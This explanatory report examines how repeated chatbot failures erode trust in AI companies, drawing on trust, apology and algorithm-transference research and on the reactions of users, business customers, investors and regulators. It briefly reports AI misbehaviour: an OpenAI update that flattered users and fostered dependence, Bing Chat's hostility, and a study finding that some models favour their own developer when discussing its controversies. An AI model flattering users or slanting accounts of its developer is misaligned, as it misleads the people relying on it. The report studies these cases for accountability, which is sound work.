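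There is less evidence that developers work this way. Kumar and colleagues write that the registry already supplies scenarios for an automated red-teaming method, but several of these researchers also developed the method, and their employer sells security products for agents. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" show that it values past failures as test material, but the prompts come from its own logs and other companies cannot use them. It is hard to find public evidence that the large chatbot developers turn AIID entries into tests. They may do so privately, and a company that does could easily show it by listing, with each release, the incident numbers its tests cover.

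## What repeated failures do to trust in a company

People can stop believing a company's promises even when it repairs a fault and reports it on time. Research on trust helps explain why a second failure can do more damage than the first. Most of that research concerns job applicants, robots and government agencies, so it is only indirect evidence of how people react to chatbot companies.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

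*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect it to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. Someone who tells a chatbot about an illness is vulnerable in this way, because the company could store the conversation carelessly or pass it to an advertiser.

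In this model, trust depends on how people judge the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular area, so a programmer may trust a chatbot with code but not with questions about medication. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that person finds acceptable, and people judge it partly by whether actions match words. People also differ in how readily they trust anyone, which matters most before they know much about the company.

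People's judgements of a company's ability, integrity and benevolence can change separately, so a company can lose trust even if its models improve every year. Bing Chat's hostility in long sessions mainly raised doubts about Microsoft's ability, because the problem seemed to surprise the company. Scatter Lab's use of private messages to train Luda mostly raised doubts about its integrity. OpenAI's flattering update, which kept users coming back, raised doubts about its benevolence.

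Mayer and colleagues wrote about trust between two parties within an organisation, such as an employee and a manager. Most users know a chatbot company only through its product and the news, so they have less evidence for judging its motives than an employee has for judging a manager's.

### When a mistake starts to look like neglect

After a first failure, people can easily believe the company tried but made a mistake. The company then usually explains the fault and promises a repair. If the same failure happens again, either the repair did not work or the company did not carry it out, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

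A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly doubt can grow. An outsider is 80% sure that a company takes repairs seriously, or odds of four to one. A company that does has a 20% chance of a similar failure in any year, and one that doesn't has a 70% chance. Each year with a failure multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The outsider's confidence falls to 53% after one such year, 25% after two and 9% after three.

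A year without a failure multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. After three bad years, the company would need four good ones to regain the outsider's original confidence.

These results depend on how often careful companies fail. If even a careful company had a 60% chance of a similar failure each year, the outsider would still be 72% sure that the company was careful after three bad years. Judging a company fairly therefore requires comparing it with rivals, which incident counts cannot do. The failures being considered must also be similar. The second unapproved change to Grok's prompt, in May 2025, was stronger evidence against xAI's controls than an unrelated fault would have been, because the company had already had a warning.

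### Apology and denial

People can also judge the same failure very differently depending on whether they think it was deliberate. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), 200 students played managers hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a video in which a recruiter told an applicant that, according to her references, she had filed an incorrect tax return in her last job. In one version she had not known the rules, and in the other she had done it on purpose. The applicant either apologised and took responsibility, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

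The table gives the students' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Accusation | Response | Her integrity | Willingness to hire her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Did not know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Did it on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Did it on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 4.45 |

Students who saw an apology rather than a denial rated the accused woman's integrity about 0.9 standard deviations higher when she was accused of ignorance, but about 1.3 standard deviations lower when she was accused of dishonesty. (The standard deviation measures how much individual ratings typically vary.)

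Kim and colleagues explain this by the way people weigh evidence. One poor performance is weak evidence of incompetence, because skilled people have bad days. But people treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of dishonesty, because they assume honest people don't act dishonestly. An apology for a dishonest act confirms that it happened, and later good behaviour does little to repair the impression, because dishonest people can also behave well when it suits them.

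In a second experiment, 444 students also learned whether an official investigation had found the applicant guilty. If she was guilty of acting on purpose, her integrity rating was 2.72 after a false denial and 2.63 after an apology. Kim and colleagues warn that people barely penalise such lies on most measures. Willingness to hire her, the measure closest to a real decision, was an exception, at 2.82 after the false denial and 4.07 after the apology.

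A company that has done something dishonest may gain from denying it, but only until the evidence comes out. Chatbot failures often leave screenshots, logs and court documents, so a false denial is risky as well as wrong. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments with participants from two countries and argues that silence neither removes suspicion of guilt, as a denial might, nor signals an intention to do better, as an apology does.

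### Apologies after the third mistake

These experiments involved a single accusation. *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) studied repeated failures by having 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes (University of Michigan School of Information, *Robot*, 2023). After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied it, explained it or promised to do better, and each participant saw only one of these responses.

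None of the responses fully restored the robot's trustworthiness, and denials consistently did worst. Apologies, explanations and promises repaired people's belief that the robot meant well, but not their confidence in its ability or integrity.

The result for denials appears to contradict the first experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which denial was the better response to an accusation of dishonesty. The results probably differ because the students had only heard a rumour about the accountant, whereas the people working with the robot had taken part in the task that went wrong. A company whose chatbot insults people in public is closer to the robot's position.

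*When Robots Say No* (2025) notes that in the robot study, the next mistake may have come before trust had time to recover. The robot study therefore does not show that three failures over several years would do the same damage. It is more relevant to a company like xAI, whose failures were sometimes only weeks apart.

Promises are a particularly risky response to failure. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites an experiment in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after it had given a simpler response. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) also warns that promises may backfire when failures recur. It cites better results from combining an apology with an explanation, and from giving detailed explanations rather than vague ones. A company that does not yet know the cause of a failure should therefore say so and not promise that it will never recur.

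Recovered trust is weak evidence that a company has fixed anything, because an explanation can restore trust without being true. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment in which blaming outside circumstances was the most effective explanation for a robot's failure, and admitting a problem of integrity was the least effective. A public relations department could learn from this to blame a rogue employee or a supplier, whether or not they were at fault.

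### Distrust that spreads to other companies

One company's failure can also reduce trust in others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care had dropped from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make such mistakes in Kentucky.

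On a scale from 1 to 7, expected mistakes averaged 5.32 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person, a fairly small difference of 0.36 standard deviations. If you picked one participant from each group at random, the one who had read about the algorithm would expect more mistakes about 60% of the time.

Longoni and colleagues found that people see algorithms as more similar to one another than humans are. When they told participants that the algorithms had little in common, the difference almost disappeared. It also disappeared when a person supervised the algorithm's decisions.

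In another of the experiments, 299 people read about an error by an algorithm, a person or a brand. They expected more errors from another algorithm (5.14) than from another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). A headline about "AI" may therefore be more likely to hurt rival developers than a headline about one company.

In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in four experiments that people generalise more from AI errors than from human ones. The researchers attribute this mainly to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research that found a similar "one bad apple" effect, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

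The brand may escape some of the blame. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) studied how consumers react when a brand causes harm. According to Longoni and colleagues' summary, people thought less badly of the brand if an algorithm had made the error than if a person had. Together, these findings suggest that a company can protect itself by blaming "the algorithm" while its rivals suffer some of the damage.

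That protection may be weaker for chatbots, because many of them, like Luda, have a name and a personality. Consumers were less forgiving when the algorithm seemed human, according to TherapyToronto's *Study suggests consumers are less forgiving of brand failures*, which reproduces the press release.

### From the laboratory to chatbots

Recent chatbot experiments mostly test apologies made by the chatbot itself. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathetic and explanatory apologies from a chatbot after a user pointed out a mistake. Users generally preferred the explanatory apologies, but they disagreed about which kind was right for invented facts, and some found the replies too long. Every chatbot in the experiment apologised exactly once, so the results do not show whether an apology is better than a correction alone or whether apologies still work after repeated mistakes.

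A chatbot's apology differs from its developer's because the chatbot can apologise in every conversation without anyone at the company knowing about the fault. Experiments that track people's trust in a named chatbot company through several real failures are hard to find.

Suspected dishonesty is likely to damage trust in a chatbot company more than a mistake would, and apologies are likely to become less effective with repetition, because similar patterns appear with both people and robots. The size of these effects is much less certain, and probably differs from the laboratory results. The students judging the accountant had no history with her and nothing to lose, whereas a chatbot user may have years of saved conversations. Longoni and colleagues studied public services, where people usually cannot choose between an algorithm and an official, but a chatbot user can often switch to a rival.

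### Users

What users say in a survey can differ from what they do. Even a careful survey can hide an important judgement by averaging it with others. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured trust in AI companies by averaging three answers: general trust on a scale from 1 to 7, whether developers put safety over profits, and whether developers can control their systems. The last two answers were scored as 1 for "no", 4 for "not sure" and 7 for "yes".

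A person who thinks the companies are able but selfish might give 4 for general trust, "no" for safety over profits and "yes" for control, for an average of 4. A person with no firm opinion, who gives 4 for general trust and is unsure about everything else, gets the same average. After a failure, a researcher should report the answers separately, because confidence in a company's skill could rise while confidence in its motives falls.

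Usage figures are more favourable to the companies. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the flattery update in April 2025. In October, two months after the Raine family sued, Sam Altman put the figure at 800 million. Neither event caused a mass departure, but they may have slowed growth. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast the number would otherwise have risen.

Mayer and colleagues give another reason for caution: people can cooperate without trust if they lack alternatives. An employee may use the chatbot their employer bought. Others may keep using a chatbot for recipes but stop telling it about their health, and a count of weekly users would not show this change.

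A company could measure the effect of a failure on trust much better than outsiders can. If a fault appears while only a random 1% of users have a new version, the company can compare them with everyone else for the next six months. It should record how often they return, what subjects they raise and how many delete their history. A fall in conversations about health among users who had the new version would be good evidence of lost trust, even if total use stayed the same.

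### Business customers

A business that builds another company's model into its product has more at stake than most individual users, because its customers may blame it for the model's failures. Researchers may also attribute those failures to the business. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures, links an incident to both the organisation that provided the system and the one that deployed it.

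Businesses can protect themselves in ways that individual users cannot. They can write reporting duties into a contract, run their own tests and keep a second supplier ready. These controls let a business work with a supplier it does not fully trust, so a renewed contract is weak evidence that the business still trusts the supplier.

Stanford HAI reports that the share of businesses with no policies on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% in 2025, and that 36% cited ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, as an influence. Failures may not have prompted this change, since new laws and standards could have done so without any loss of trust. Having a policy also does not mean that a business checks its suppliers. In the same survey, 59% of businesses named gaps in knowledge as an obstacle and 48% named a lack of money.

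Contract cancellations would be better evidence. A researcher could compare how many customers left a supplier in the three months after a publicised failure with how many left its rivals. But suppliers rarely publish these figures, and the comparison would understate the damage if distrust spread to the rivals.

### Investors

Share prices can quickly show whether investors expect a failure to cost money, but a single fall is hard to interpret. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023, after people noticed a factual error in an advertisement for its Bard chatbot. Microsoft had presented Bing Chat the day before, so investors may have been more worried about competition than about the error.

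Researchers usually measure how an event affects a company's share price with an event study. They estimate how the share would have moved that day given the rest of the market, subtract this from the actual movement, and average the difference over many events. If a company's shares typically move by 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, a 0.5% loss from a single failure is too small to distinguish from ordinary movement. A study would need about 70 separate failures to have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of that size.

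Share prices are a poor measure of lost trust for many of the companies behind the best-known failures. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time of the flattery update, and neither did xAI when Grok praised Hitler. Microsoft, Google and Meta were publicly traded but earned most of their money from other products, so a chatbot failure could badly damage trust in the chatbot without moving the share price.

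An unchanged share price may also mean that investors do not expect courts or regulators to make the company pay for the harm. In that case, the price would not show that the harm was small.

### Regulators

Regulators can act against a company even if its customers stay loyal. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, according to CBS News. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

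A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not show that either company broke the law. The inquiry also doesn't prove that repeated failures caused the agency to lose trust, because regulators can open a case for political or legal reasons. But the inquiry is already a burden on the companies, and Anthropic said it could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which gives it a reason to examine companies' promises. If a company announces that it tests every new version for a certain fault, the agency can demand the test results. A false promise that would do little damage to users' trust could then become evidence in a legal case.

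### Do failures cost companies little?

People who say that failures do companies little harm can point to ChatGPT's growth, Scatter Lab's small fine and the annulment of OpenAI's fine in Italy. Scatter Lab also attracted a large young audience with its next platform, Zeta.

The claim is probably right about user numbers in the first months after a failure, at least for a popular product, but it is too strong in general. Scatter Lab had to withdraw Luda, and OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits whose cost nobody yet knows. Rivals may also bear some of the costs, so a company that counts only its own losses will underestimate the total.

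Continued use can be part of the failure, as with the OpenAI update that made its chatbot flatter users. A company that treats daily visits as proof of trust would be least likely to notice that the users it harms most have become dependent on its chatbot.

### What makes a promise of repair credible

Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi note in a review of earlier research that an apology seems more sincere if it mentions changes in procedure. But a company can describe a new procedure without following it. Outsiders have better reason to believe a promise if it is specific enough that they can tell when the company has broken it, and if someone outside the company can check.

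The table gives some common promises and what outsiders would need to check them.

| Promise | Evidence that would let outsiders check it |
|---|---|
| "We have added tests for this fault" | The number of prompts, the pass mark and the result for each version |
| "Unsafe answers have fallen by half" | The rates before and after, on the same test |
| "Someone now reviews every change" | A record of changes and approvals that an auditor can inspect |
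| "The fault affected very few users" | The company's method of counting, and access to the logs for a regulator |

An action that requires a sacrifice is also more convincing than a statement. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which a company with no intention of keeping its promises would have been less willing to do.

Outsiders can check less about AI developers than they could in 2024. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers' disclosure out of 100, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI names training data, computing resources and effects after release as major gaps.

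Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added new questions and rated some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI, which scored 14. Adding three companies that scored 14 to ten that averaged 58 would by itself lower the average to about 48. The average is therefore a poor measure of how much any one company's disclosure changed, but a score of 40 still means outsiders lack a great deal of information.

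These gaps make every kind of failure covered here harder for outsiders to check. If a company doesn't publish details of its training data, people outside it cannot tell whether it used private messages, as Scatter Lab did. They also need figures on effects after release to tell whether a repair reduced the number of harmful replies. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company with a low score may have made a thorough repair, but it has no good way to convince sceptics.

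Chatbots are not a reliable source on their own developers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to treat their own company's controversies more favourably than other models did. The study found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. One of the most extreme responses described a month-long delay in customer support as a fair complaint, but a matter of service quality, "not a trust-breaking one".

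A company that has already broken a promise can still make a useful one if it promises only what it can control. Although it cannot guarantee that its chatbot will never produce another slur, it can commit to giving an outside tester the regression test for the last failure, letting the tester run it on the live product every three months, and publishing the results even when they are bad.
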